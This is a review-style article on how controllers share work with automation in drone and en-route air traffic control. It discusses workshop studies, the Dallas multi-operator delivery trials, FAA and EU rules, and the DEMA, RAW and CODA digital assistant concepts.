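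Five people with experience of air traffic control discussed the scenario in a second workshop, held by video. They liked the temporary geofences because a controller can plan for them, but pointed out that ordinary aircraft never run exactly on time, so the plans would need constant revision. They also doubted that a human would always have time to react, and concluded that automation or somebody else would have to take over when there wasn't time. None of them could say which drones should have priority, or who should decide.

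### Separating two delivery services

Because timing had come up so often, the researchers played out the conflict between the two hubs in the simulator and charted it on a Score. They changed the story so that the operator separates the services after their approval but before their first flight, whereas Sam acts when the drones are already getting in each other's way. The episode took 3 minutes and 23 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres a second to cover about 3 kilometres, which is a good reason to separate services in advance.

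| Time | What the operator does | Points and levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0:13–0:26 | Adds services A and B, sees that their routes cross, reads A's speed, altitude and number of drones per minute | Action and perception on 3, decision on 6 |
| 0:35–0:51 | Starts simulating A, reads B's plan, notices that both use the same altitudes, starts simulating B | Action on 2, perception on 3, decision on 6 |
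| 1:02–1:33 | Fast-forwards to full traffic, finds the predicted conflicts, inspects both hubs | Perception on 2 |
| 1:33–1:36 | Decides to clear the air above the hubs of passing traffic, looks at the crossing routes between them | Decision on 4, 5 and 6, perception on 2 |
| 1:47–1:56 | Puts a geofence around each hub that admits only the hub's own drones, adjusts its position | Action on 3, then on 2 |
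| 2:08–2:22 | Checks the effect, decides that the conflicts between the hubs also need solving, inspects them closely | Perception on 2, decision on 4, 5 and 6 |
| 2:40 | Moves service A to different flight levels | Action on 2 |
| 2:54–3:23 | Sees the conflicts disappear, fast-forwards to look for new ones, concludes that the services are separate | Perception on 2, decision on 6 |

The published timeline contains 31 points, which fall on the levels as follows.

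| Level | Perception | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5. Effects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Values | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Generic | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Implementations | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 1. Physical | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On level 6, the operator's view of the problem changes twice. The operator first suspects that two crossing services will conflict, then sees the problem as passing traffic above the hubs, and finally as two services using the same altitudes. The goals on level 5 change too, from avoiding conflicts between services above the hubs to avoiding them in the space between the hubs. The operator also starts with a general aim, an efficient airspace with few conflicts, which the researchers mark separately because nobody decides on it during the episode.

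On level 4, the operator judges three times whether there are enough conflicts to justify stepping in. The simulator marks each predicted conflict, but it does not help with this judgement because it does not show how many conflicts would be too many or how much a geofence would lengthen the firms' routes. The heat map in the earlier prototype did display a measure on this level.

Everything the operator sees and does is on levels 2 and 3. A geofence that admits only one firm's drones is a reusable plan on level 3, and fitting it around a particular hub belongs on level 2. The researchers deliberately left level 1 empty because they expected too many drones for anyone to steer individually, so the operator can redirect a whole service but not a single drone. In the tower, by contrast, all the controller's perception points were on level 1.

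The operator changed nothing in the airspace for the first 1 minute and 47 seconds, more than half of the episode. A design that called people in only when a conflict was imminent would shorten this period first. The exact figures mean little, though, because the researchers played the scenario and variations of it several times, so the recording doesn't show how quickly a controller would solve the problem the first time they saw it.

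Some of the points are also debatable. Three decisions, on three different levels, are all timed at 1:33, and the analysts must have inferred at least some of them. The analysts count starting a simulation as an action but fast-forwarding it as a perception, although neither affects real traffic.

### A helicopter that lands somewhere else

In the second workshop, a participant wondered what would happen if the ambulance helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital. Sam's geofence would then be in the wrong place. The participants considered a geofence that moves with the helicopter, a temporary one at the new site, and a dedicated tube, which is an air corridor closed to other traffic.

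The first two fit the system easily, but the tube doesn't. The researchers had built their concept on free flight, in which drones choose their own routes wherever no restriction applies. If the system routed all drones through a grid of tubes, a controller could easily reserve one for the helicopter. In a free-flight system, a controller who sees that a tube would be best can't create one, because the software doesn't include tubes. The designers' frame on level 6 has determined which plans exist on level 3, and therefore what anyone can do on levels 2 and 1.

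Tubes would also limit how much traffic the controller could handle. In *A Traffic Control Framework for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Gupta, Abhiram and colleagues (2023) simulated drones in one-way lanes made of cells 200 metres long, with at most one drone in each cell and at least one empty cell between drones. Only one drone at a time could use the intersection they tested, and traffic backed up when drones entered above a certain rate. If a city chose tubes because of the occasional helicopter, drones might have to queue even on days without one.

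The display has a similar effect. The simulator's map shows routes and conflicts over an aerial photograph, which directs the operator's attention to collisions in the air. If it also showed where crowds had gathered, the operator might think about what a falling drone would hit. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* predicts that a simpler map would make separating drones more efficient but make it harder for the operator to notice that separation is not the main problem.

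Even with the right tools, there may be too little time to move the drones out of the way, because their speed is limited whoever gives the order. If the controller leaves the task to the system, the system may have no procedure for a helicopter that changes its destination, or it may exempt drones that the controller would have moved.

### Whose goals count

In the study's design, the drone firms steer their own drones and adapt general plans to particular flights (levels 1 and 2). The controller sets up and monitors the geofences and route structures (level 3) and sets limits on risk, congestion and noise (level 4). The goals on level 5 come from several parties. A delivery firm wants speed, city planners may want less noise, and the police want priority, but all of them must follow national and international rules.

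Conflicts between these goals are handled at level 4, where someone has to decide how much delay to accept for a quieter street. Lundberg and colleagues leave open whether that is the controller, the drone firm or the system itself. They add that the parties also need a common way of measuring. Otherwise, a firm that averages noise over a whole day and a city that counts loud flights after midnight could disagree about whether the same traffic met the same goal.

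The study defines human autonomy as the freedom to reason without constraints from authority or preconceptions. More autonomy for one party often means less for another. For example, the geofence around hub A frees firm A's drones from passing traffic but makes firm B's drones take a longer route. Once the controller authorises a plan, both firms have to follow it.

A single person can also lose autonomy on one level by having it on another. A controller who steered every drone would have no time to plan or to reconsider the situation. Lundberg and colleagues argue that automating the steering can therefore increase the controller's autonomy by freeing them to plan early, while many options are still open.

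This is plausible only if the controller gets to do the planning. In the researchers' own design, the controller works mainly on levels 2 and 3, and rules made by others restrict the levels above. The researchers also see how automation could continue to spread to higher levels. Once everyone accepts that the task is to remove conflicts, it is tempting to let the system also place the geofences and judge the results, until people have no part in the work. The workshop participants' nickname for the system suggests they thought this had already begun to happen to them.

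The study's evidence is most useful for suggesting possibilities. At most nine people took part in the two workshops, nearly all of them from air traffic control. No delivery firm or city planner was there to represent its own goals, although the researchers had consulted other groups in earlier work. The participants found the simulated events realistic, but the researchers rate the simulation's fidelity as medium and have not tested the design in the field. Their Score leaves out disturbances, one of the first workshop's four themes. It also shows only one way of separating two services, without comparing it to another method or interface. Gupta and colleagues fairly criticize the framework's papers for giving no details of how to manage traffic, although the study was meant to examine autonomy, not to supply a traffic system.

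### Dallas has no Sam

Delivery companies now share the airspace over the suburbs of Dallas, and their software keeps their drones apart without an air traffic controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises the companies. When it first allowed several commercial operators to fly in the same airspace beyond their pilots' sight, it described a system in which the industry manages the airspace under FAA oversight (FAA, 2024).

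Before a flight, the operator's software shares where and when the drone will be, compares this with other operators' plans and changes the route if they conflict. According to FAA slides, the arrangement may also include services that monitor whether drones keep to their plans and process airspace constraints. Operators remain responsible for keeping to their plans. The evaluation covers flights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) in uncontrolled airspace.

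Sam solved the two-hub problem by giving each service its own airspace, which stays closed to the other service even when empty. The Dallas software coordinates individual flights in time as well as space, so two companies can use the same airspace a few minutes apart. People no longer need to notice that routes cross, but they also have no obvious occasion to ask whether one company should be flying there at all.

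The best-known results come from two of the companies, Flytrex and Wing, which began coordinating this way in May 2025. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reports about 8,000 deliveries in January and February 2026 in Little Elm and Wylie, where both companies operate. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days and reported no conflicts.

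The result is encouraging, but traffic was light compared with the Swedish scenario, averaging 258 flights a day. If the companies spread these over ten hours and each flight lasted ten minutes, only about four drones would have been in the air at once across both areas. Daily flights rose by 215% from January to February, so traffic was heavier by the end. Neither McNabb nor Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) reports how many plans the software had to change, so the figures don't show how many conflicts there would have been without it. The companies also supplied the figures themselves. The programme had grown to 17 operators and service providers by January 2026, and a denser mix of companies would be a harder test.

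### Keeping drones away from helicopters

Sharing plans separates drones only from other drones in the system. People still do much of the work of keeping them away from aircraft outside it, such as helicopters. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a commercial operator whose staff watch nearby aircraft from an operations centre and direct drones away from them. Some drones can also manoeuvre away on their own.

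The staff see other aircraft mainly through ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its position, altitude and speed. Some aircraft, including gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters, aren't required to carry it. Regulations generally prohibit small drones from broadcasting over ADS-B, partly because so many of them could overload the frequencies, so a helicopter pilot can't rely on it to show where the drones are. Cameras, microphones and radar can fill some of the gaps, but most FAA waivers for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight rely on ADS-B. GAO recommended that the FAA set clear roles and technical milestones for how drones and other aircraft will communicate, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

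Under existing rules, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. A proposed rule, Part 108, would require aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The rule would make exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and for busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas.

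These provisions would also affect the ambulance helicopter that the workshop participant asked about. A helicopter flying to the hospital's heliport would keep its priority, but one landing in a field outside the city might have priority only if it was broadcasting its position. The FAA asked for more comments on these provisions in January 2026. On 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, the final rule was still under federal review.

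Part 108 would also replace much of the current waiver system. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified operators could routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without a waiver for each case. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025.

### Who decides under U-space

The European Union's framework for drone traffic management, U-space, keeps a defined role for controllers. Sam's scenario corresponds to U4, the most advanced of U-space's planned stages, which Lundberg and colleagues described in 2021 as still exploratory. The EU regulations that took effect in January 2023 cover more basic services.

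Under these regulations, national authorities designate the airspace, and certified service providers authorise each flight after checking it against the flights they and other providers have already authorised. Drone operators must follow the authorisation and act on the traffic information they receive to avoid collisions. Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, controllers can temporarily close part of it to drones to make room for crewed aircraft. They restrict the airspace, as Sam does with a geofence, and leave individual drones to their operators.

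The regulations also set priorities, which the second workshop left open. Special operations, including police and medical flights, go first, and everyone else is served in order of request. This is easy to automate, but it fixes the trade-off between urgency and order of request in advance. An ordinary parcel flight requested at 9:00 goes before a more urgent one requested at 9:01, without a controller weighing the two.

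### How many drones one person oversees

Permissions for flights beyond the pilot's sight have historically required one pilot for each drone, according to DroneXL (2026). This has begun to change in the United States. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026), a post from the drone maker Skydio, reports that the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026, and by late March the police in New York City, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Omaha had similar approvals. Sunflower Labs (2026), which makes security drones, then announced a waiver for one pilot and six drones.

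Delivery companies have similar permissions. A *Certificate of Waiver* from the FAA allows Wing's pilots to operate more than one drone at a time. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Zipline and its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* for Manna allow this together with flights beyond the pilot's sight.

A thousand drones in the air would need 250 pilots if each pilot handled four drones, or 167 if each handled six. That is more people than the same traffic would need at an air traffic controller's usual load, but a drone pilot also has to deal with faults in the drones themselves, and several drones may need help at the same moment. Researchers have tried to solve the problem of dividing a pilot's attention by computing schedules for checking each drone.

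The permitted numbers are also legal limits, so they don't show how many drones a person can safely manage. That number depends on what the pilot has to do for each drone, and Skydio's announcement did not include the conditions attached to the approvals. Part 108 may move responsibility away from the individual pilot altogether. According to *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from the training company Drone U, the proposal would give an operations supervisor final authority over a whole fleet, while flight coordinators oversee the flights as they happen.

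## What an en-route controller can delegate to a digital assistant

Unlike the operators in the drone scenarios, en-route controllers still clear every aircraft individually. A digital assistant can relieve them only by taking over part of that work. That part has to be separable from the rest, because controllers gain very little from delegating an aircraft if they have to keep checking what the assistant is doing with it.

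Lundberg and colleagues (2024) compared how operators in Swedish air, sea and rail traffic control break up their own work. They hoped that designers could reuse operator-support tools from one field in another, which depends on how similar the work is.

### Three late discoveries

Operators from the three fields first met for a day with the researchers and chose a problem they all recognised, in which something in the traffic departs from the plan and the operator notices late. At a second full-day workshop, eight experts modelled one such episode for each field. Three came from sea, three from rail and two from air traffic control, where a third could not attend. All eight had more than five years of experience, and six still worked as operators.

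Each group looked at a series of traffic pictures and discussed whether the situation was realistic. The experts spent ten minutes writing down what they would decide, what they would do and what information they would need, then arranged their notes on a whiteboard timeline with the Joint Control Framework's six cognitive levels. The researchers later split each timeline into several, one for each process the operator was dealing with.

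| | Air (en route) | Sea | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's authority | Gives clearances to pilots | Gives information and advice, but the ship's master decides | Sets the signals and switches along the track |
| Main concern | Safety, then efficiency | Safety, the environment and smooth traffic | Efficiency, because other systems deal with hazards |
| What the operator missed | Two aircraft coming back into conflict | A ship that missed a turn and headed for shallow water | A signal that still showed "stop" |
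| What else was going on | A request for a direct route | A call from another ship | Only general monitoring |
| How the operator found out | By checking the traffic and the conflict display | By scanning the traffic | The train driver phoned |
| If nobody acts | The risk grows | The risk grows | The train stands still and the delay grows |

In the air episode, the controller solves a conflict between aircraft A and B, then turns to one between B and C. While the controller handles a request for a direct route for aircraft D, A and B come back into conflict. The conflict display shows this, but the controller doesn't notice it for four to five minutes and acts just in time to keep the aircraft separated. In that time, two airliners flying head-on at the speeds in the earlier example would get 60 to 75 nautical miles closer. The timings are approximate because the experts were describing a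 typical situation, not a recorded one.

The differences in authority matter most after the discovery. The air traffic controller can instruct an aircraft to turn or climb. The vessel operator has to ask the ship what it is doing, work out with the crew what has gone wrong and offer advice, which takes attention away from other ships for much longer. The rail operator only has to check that it is safe to proceed and change the signal. This is quick, but the operator may also have to deal with delays to other trains caused by the stopped one.

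### Between the whole picture and a single vehicle

All three operators monitored the traffic as a whole and dealt with individual vehicles. The study's main finding is that they also worked at a level in between, on what Lundberg and colleagues call a *process in focus*, a bounded piece of traffic work that the operator treats as one problem. It can involve one or more vehicles and sometimes their surroundings, such as the islands near a ship.

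In the air episode, the controller focuses on two processes: solving the conflicts among aircraft A, B and C, and handling the request for a direct route. A list of aircraft would not show that A, B and C form a single problem.

The operator does the framing (level 6 of the framework), which means deciding where each process begins and ends. Another controller might have treated the conflict between A and B as finished once solved, and the one between B and C as a new problem.

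Moving from general monitoring to a process in focus is a weak point because it depends on the operator noticing that something needs attention. The displays mostly show the positions and status of individual vehicles (level 1), and the operator has to work out from these what is going on. The operator also has to handle the processes already in focus, and the longer one takes, the longer the operator may go without scanning for the next. A radio or telephone call can interrupt both the monitoring and the handling of a process.

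The rail episode shows that distraction isn't the only cause. The operator wasn't busy with another problem, but overlooked a small white symbol on the screen because they did not expect that signal to be at "stop". They had no reason to focus on the train until its driver called.

A warning tool doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The air traffic controller had one, and it detected the returning conflict. But controllers can't act on every warning, because early predictions depend on uncertain inputs such as wind forecasts, and some predicted conflicts never happen. Controllers also have to keep up their own scan of the traffic, which a warning can interrupt. Lundberg and colleagues therefore doubt that more alarms or brighter symbols alone would help much.

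They discuss two larger changes. Automation could take over all general monitoring and direct the controller from one problem to the next. It would then have to find every kind of problem, and the controller would need time to understand each one before acting. Alternatively, the controller and the automation could share the monitoring, and the automation could adapt to what the controller is doing. For example, it might hold back a minor reminder while the controller is solving an urgent conflict.

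This second approach, called flexible automation, requires software to recognise the operator's current process in focus, although that process's boundaries exist mainly in the operator's mind. If the software frames the situation differently from the operator, the two could work against each other. Swedish rail operators already have a milder version of this problem. They can have the system set several switches in a row automatically, but they usually turn the function off because it interferes with how far ahead they are planning.

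The study covers one episode from each of three fields, and the researchers chose all three because they involved a late discovery. It therefore can't show how common such discoveries are, or that they are the main problem in any of the fields. The process in focus is better supported, because the researchers found it when they separated the timelines and had not selected the episodes for it. The process in focus also suggests checking whether any task proposed for delegation covers a whole process as the controller sees it.

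### Three jobs for an assistant

In a workshop reported in 2025, Lundberg and colleagues explored what controllers might delegate to a Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant (DEMA). They had prepared two concepts as working prototypes in the UTM City simulator, set up to resemble an en-route controller's display. Both were meant to reach Level 2 of EASA's classification, where people delegate tasks to a system. The group designed a third concept during the workshop.

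#### Coordination at a sector border

In the first concept, DEMA-1, the assistant contacts the controller of a neighbouring sector to agree on a route that passes close to the border. The test scenario had one aircraft flying north to south and another flying the opposite way.

The participants thought this was workable. Their main complaint was that DEMA-1 showed too much detail about traffic in the other sector, which did not interest them. The sector border already divides responsibility between two controllers, so the concept needed no new division. The controller only had to answer a limited question. The design uses a variant of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a way for automation to consult a person about problems it can't resolve alone.

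#### Conflict resolution

In the test scenario, three aircraft are flying north close together while a fourth crosses their path. DEMA-2 offers to take charge of the crossing aircraft and resolve its conflicts with the other three.

The participants worried that another pilot could ask for a new route at any time and upset DEMA-2's plan, and they didn't know how the assistant would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if it solved most conflicts and handed back only some of the difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a similar problem in 1983: designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate.

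DEMA-2 also showed controllers what they would already know from working with the same traffic, namely the aircraft's routes and the location of the conflict. They wanted to know instead what DEMA-2 would take into account and how flexibly it would react if the other aircraft changed their plans. Without that, they could not predict what it would do, and so could not plan their own work around it.

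#### Watching for a direct route

The participants designed DEMA-3 for a flight from Norway across Swedish airspace to Poland. The aircraft can't take the most direct route straight after take-off, so it starts out further east. Later it can turn onto a direct route that passes west of a restricted area. If it stays on its original course too long, it has to go around the eastern side, which takes longer and burns more fuel.

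It can take as long as 30 minutes before the aircraft is free to turn. With DEMA-3, the work would go as follows:

1. Soon after take-off, the controller tells DEMA-3 to watch for a direct route and report when one is available.
2. DEMA-3 repeatedly uses an existing tool to check whether the direct route is clear of restricted areas.
3. When it is clear, DEMA-3 notifies the controller and opens the conflict probe with the new route already displayed.
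4. The controller spends about 10 seconds checking the route for conflicts with other aircraft, then decides whether to clear the aircraft to take it.

Suppose a controller working without DEMA-3 checked the route every two minutes for half an hour, at 10 seconds a check. That would be 15 checks and two and a half minutes of work for one flight. The controller would also have to remember the checks amid other work, and forgetting one would mean another late discovery. With DEMA-3, the controller deals with the route only twice, when delegating the checks and when the route opens up.

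The pilot would not notice much difference. If the controller has time to make the checks promptly, the aircraft gets the same direct route whether a person or DEMA-3 operates the tool.

### When the timer runs out

Every exchange with DEMA-1 and DEMA-2 had a timer. If the controller did nothing before the timer ran out, DEMA took a default action. This kept the assistant from waiting indefinitely while traffic moved on, but it also meant that being too busy to answer had the same effect as choosing the default.

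The default therefore affects who has authority. If silence means "no", the assistant needs the controller's approval, which is level 5 on the ten-level automation scale. If silence means "yes", the controller has only a limited time to veto the action, which is level 6. For DEMA-1, a default of "yes" could let an aircraft fly along the border without the controller having considered it, while a default of "no" might only delay that aircraft. For DEMA-2, a default of "yes" would give the assistant control of an aircraft that nobody had chosen to delegate.

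Lundberg and colleagues do not report how long the timers were or what each default was. The 2024 air episode suggests that both matter. A controller who overlooks a conflict for four minutes could overlook a request for just as long, although a window that opens on the screen is probably harder to miss than a new entry in a conflict display. The busiest controllers are also the most likely to let a timer run out, so a safe default would have to create no extra work for them.

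### Why the conflict was hard to split

The controllers saw all four aircraft as parts of one changing situation. The proposed delegation split that situation, although DEMA-2's task looks self-contained because it concerns one aircraft and its conflicts.

Four aircraft form six pairs, and the two aircraft in each pair have to stay separated. If DEMA-2 takes the crossing aircraft, it becomes responsible for the three pairs that include that aircraft, and the controller keeps the three pairs among the northbound aircraft. Each of DEMA-2's pairs still contains an aircraft the controller is managing.

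Suppose the pilot of the middle northbound aircraft asks to climb. The controller can check the new altitude against the other two northbound aircraft, but DEMA-2's plan may depend on the middle one staying at its current altitude. The controller could look up the plan before answering, but that would take much of the time the delegation was supposed to save. Or the controller could approve the climb and let DEMA-2 revise its plan, but the new plan might send the crossing aircraft somewhere the controller had intended to use.

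Giving DEMA-2 all four aircraft would remove this overlap, but the delegated task would be much larger and riskier, and a fifth aircraft could still enter the area and become part of the problem. The paper concludes that designers need to consider what counts as an independent traffic process before deciding what an assistant should take over.

DEMA-3's task is easier to separate because it concerns one aircraft and a fixed restricted area. Other aircraft don't affect whether the route avoids that area. The controller still checks the route for conflicts with other aircraft.

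### Trusting the tools more than the assistant

DEMA-3 operates two tools that Swedish controllers already have, the restricted-area probe and the conflict probe. The participants trusted it to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts, and regarded this as a good intermediate step. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the participants' trust was in the tools rather than in the more abstract idea of an assistant. If so, developers would have to build trust in each basic function first, and trust in DEMA would follow.

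Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the controllers were familiar with both probes. The paper's alternative explanation is that the controllers were thinking about the purpose of each check. Looking for a shorter route serves efficiency, while looking for conflicts serves safety, and people may be more cautious about delegating safety tasks. The two goals overlap here, though, because if DEMA-3 wrongly reported that a route was clear, the controller might send the aircraft towards a restricted area.

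It's also possible that the controllers were right about how reliable the tools are. To check a route against a restricted area, software has to predict one aircraft's path relative to fixed boundaries. To check for conflicts, it has to predict where several aircraft will be at the same time, and wind or a new clearance may change any of their paths.

Researchers could test these explanations experimentally, for example by giving DEMA an unfamiliar but accurate tool for finding shorter routes. If controllers delegated to it as readily as to the restricted-area probe, familiarity would matter less than suspected. Telling controllers how often each tool had been wrong would show whether they trust more accurate tools more.

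The workshop was too small to settle what a controller can delegate to a digital assistant. Five people with air traffic control expertise took part, but one joined online and contributed less, and another came only for the design session. Of the three who attended throughout, one had 25 years of experience, another had 35, and the third had trained as a controller but never worked as one. Only two people tested the prototypes, on one traffic situation for each concept.

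The participants' objections to DEMA-2 are still useful because they identify a specific way the design could fail. Their approval of DEMA-3 is weaker evidence, because they had just helped to design it. The group played it through in the simulator, but the study did not measure whether it reduced workload.

### Plotting assistants on two axes

The researchers aimed for the same EASA level with DEMA-1 and DEMA-2, so that level can't explain why controllers accepted one and doubted the other. The 2026 matrix by Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou adds the six cognitive levels (LACC) as a second axis to the levels of automation (LOA).

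The matrix has its origins in HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants for aviation that began in 2022 and has 15 partners. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report on the European Commission's research website, lists the LACC-LOA framework among the project's results. It also describes six assistants, which are probably the six that the 2026 article assessed:

- a cockpit assistant for pilots startled by a sudden event
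- a cockpit assistant for planning and changing routes
- an assistant for people who coordinate urban air traffic, such as drones and air taxis
- an assistant that helps tower controllers with routine tasks for approaching aircraft
- an assistant that analyses data to improve safety at an airport
- an assistant that monitors the risk of infectious diseases spreading inside an airport

These jobs have little in common apart from aviation. The cockpit assistant for startled pilots has to help within seconds, while the one for airport safety can look for patterns in records of past events. Both might leave the final decision to a person and so have the same level of automation, even though their cognitive work would be very different.

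Most of the six concepts spanned several levels of automation, probably because an assistant does several things and its users don't want to give up the same amount of control over each. According to Linköping University's *HAIKU* page, the urban air traffic assistant is meant to help with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and non-standard situations. It could carry out a repetitive task by itself but only offer information when something unusual happens. A single rating would either leave out one of these levels or average them.

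Lundberg and colleagues argue that adding the cognitive axis helps show how a new system could affect people's influence over what happens. For example, an assistant that takes over many small tasks on level 1 may free a controller to plan, while one that takes over a single decision on level 6 can determine what everyone else works on.

The three DEMA concepts can serve as an example, using EASA's levels to measure the amount of automation. In the 2025 study, the displayed routes and DEMA-3's checks are at level 2, and the conflict location and the opening of the conflict probe are at level 1. The other positions are estimates based on what each task would require.

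| Cognitive level | Gives the controller information (EASA 1A) | Carries out delegated work (EASA 2A) |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | | DEMA-2: recognises that a change by another aircraft has created a new problem |
| 5. Goals | | |
| 4. Values | | DEMA-2: weighs a longer route for the aircraft against a larger safety margin |
| 3. Generic | | DEMA-1: follows the procedure for coordinating with another sector<br>DEMA-2: chooses between a turn and a change of altitude |
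| 2. Implementations | DEMA-1 and DEMA-2: show the aircraft's routes<br>DEMA-3: shows the direct route in the conflict probe | DEMA-1: negotiates a particular route<br>DEMA-2: fits its solution to the four aircraft<br>DEMA-3: checks the route for restricted areas |
| 1. Physical | DEMA-1 and DEMA-2: show where the conflict is | DEMA-3: opens the conflict probe |

Even DEMA-3, the simplest of the three, spans two levels of automation. It checks for restricted areas for the controller, but it only presents information about conflicts. EASA classifies a system by the highest level it qualifies for, so it would classify the whole assistant as 2A. That label would not show the division that made the controllers comfortable with the assistant.

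The grid also shows that all three concepts do delegated work, but only DEMA-2's extends up to level 6, because it would have to recognise when its original problem had turned into another one. The controllers' questions about how it would react to changes were largely about this. A designer could keep DEMA-2 on levels 2 and 3 and have it return the aircraft to the controller whenever another aircraft changed its route. That would make it more predictable, but it might hand the problem back just when the controller had become busy.

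The matrix doesn't account for everything that mattered to the controllers. The two probes used by DEMA-3 do the same kind of cognitive work, at level 2. If DEMA-3 also judged whether the route was free of conflicts, both checks would be in the same cell, but the participants were willing to delegate only one of them. A designer would still need to ask how reliable each check is and what would happen if it were wrong.

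## Moving work between controller and assistant as conditions change

An assistant may hand a problem back to the controller when the controller is already busy. Two designs for en-route control try to prevent this by tracking the controller's workload. In the first, automation handles most of the traffic and consults the controller when it reaches a limit. In the second, the controller handles the traffic and an assistant takes over minor tasks as the load rises.

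### Asking before it is too late

*Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) describes an imagined future system in which automation works on levels 1 to 3 of the Joint Control Framework, resolving conflicts and carrying out plans. The controller works on levels 4 to 6, setting goals, making longer-term plans and coordinating with other people. Both work on the same traffic at the same time.

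In their example, flight SAS123 is about to cross close behind KLM456 at the same altitude, with less than the required 5 nautical miles between them. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right. However, aircraft normally have to stay 2.5 nautical miles from the sector border, and this turn would bring SAS123 1.7 miles closer than that. A left turn also solves the conflict but makes the flight longer. The automation has no authority to ask the neighbouring sector for an exception, so it consults the controller in four steps:

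1. The automation detects the conflict, compares the two turns and finds that the better one needs an exception.
2. It works out whether to consult the controller, when to do so and how to present the problem.
3. The controller reads the question, decides whether to call the neighbouring sector and gives the automation an answer.
4. The automation turns SAS123 right if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, or there is no answer, it turns the aircraft left.

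The second step depends on three times. The first is the deadline for an answer, when SAS123 has to start its turn. The second is the latest time to ask, set a fixed interval before the deadline so that the controller always has time to think. The third is the earliest time to ask, which the controller can adjust. If the automation asked much earlier, the wind or traffic could change and make the question pointless.

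Suppose SAS123 has to turn by 10:12, the controller needs two minutes to answer, and the earliest time to ask is eight minutes before the turn. The automation can then ask at any time from 10:04 to 10:10. If the controller is busy with another problem until 10:07, the automation waits until then to ask. If the controller is still busy at 10:10, the automation turns SAS123 left without asking.

To choose when to move work, the automation has to monitor the controller, for example through eye tracking and the controller's use of the system. It also needs a calibrated limit for how much work is too much. Nylin and colleagues assume that this information is available.

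### Why the level of information stays the same

The automation could ask whether it may turn SAS123 right by a certain number of degrees, but the controller would then have to study the traffic to find out why the turn was necessary and what it would affect. A better question would explain that the automation proposes flying 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rules allow, to solve a conflict efficiently, and that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. Both questions ask the controller to approve an action, so they are at the same level of automation. However, the first is on level 3 of the framework, while the second is on level 5, where the controller is already working.

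The timing adapts because a controller's workload can change from one minute to the next. The level stays fixed because Nylin and colleagues expect the controller's role, and therefore the level of the work, to be fairly constant. In an earlier draft, they also wrote that the automation could not detect a change of level as it happened. A fixed level also makes the questions predictable, which helps with timing. If some questions required the controller to investigate individual aircraft and others didn't, the automation could not estimate how long an answer would take.

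The assumption that the level stays constant is questionable. The tower controller in the landing episode moved between levels 1 and 6 within a single clearance, and en-route controllers today also switch between individual aircraft and larger problems. The assumption is more plausible for the imagined system, where automation handles individual aircraft, but nobody has yet worked in that role.

The workspace is only for problems that are not safety-critical. If the controller doesn't answer, the flight takes a longer route but stays separated from other traffic. Because the default is always safe, silence doesn't create the ambiguity it does in DEMA's timed requests. If controllers often missed questions, that would also be a sign that something was wrong with the system.

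A more serious gap in the design is that the automation can consult controllers only about limits it recognises. Its creators say controllers would not need to monitor it, because it would consult them when necessary. But if it failed to detect the conflict, it would not consult the controller, who would be thinking about goals instead of watching the two aircraft. Nylin and colleagues leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems.

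The example was scripted in a simulator to study its timing, but controllers did not test the design. The closest evidence comes from DEMA-1, which used a variant of the workspace. The complaints about its unnecessary detail fit the idea of matching information to the controller's role.

### CODA's three triggers

CODA, the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, is a European research project. Its assistant moves work in the other direction, from the controller to the machine. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its rules and prototype. Three indices determine how much the assistant does:

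- *Traffic* covers the number and density of aircraft, how many are entering or leaving the sector, and how complicated their routes are.
- *Task load* covers routine tasks that are waiting and the controller's recent interactions with the system.
- *Operator readiness* is an estimate of states such as workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, based on signals such as brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and voice.

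The name of the third index is misleading, because a high value means that the controller has less capacity to spare.

Each index is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for a prediction of the near future. CODA combines the two values as follows:

score = (weight of the present × current value) + (weight of the future × predicted value)

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and predicted to be high scores 2.5. If task load scores 2 and readiness scores 1.5, CODA uses the highest of the three scores, 2.5, rather than their average. Heavy traffic can therefore trigger more assistance even if the controller has few tasks waiting.

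CODA changes mode only after the score has stayed beyond a threshold for a minimum time. It uses different thresholds for increasing and reducing assistance, so a score that hovers around one value doesn't make the assistant switch back and forth.

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns all tasks |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
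| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking over a task and notifies the controller | Vetoes the transfer or takes the task back |

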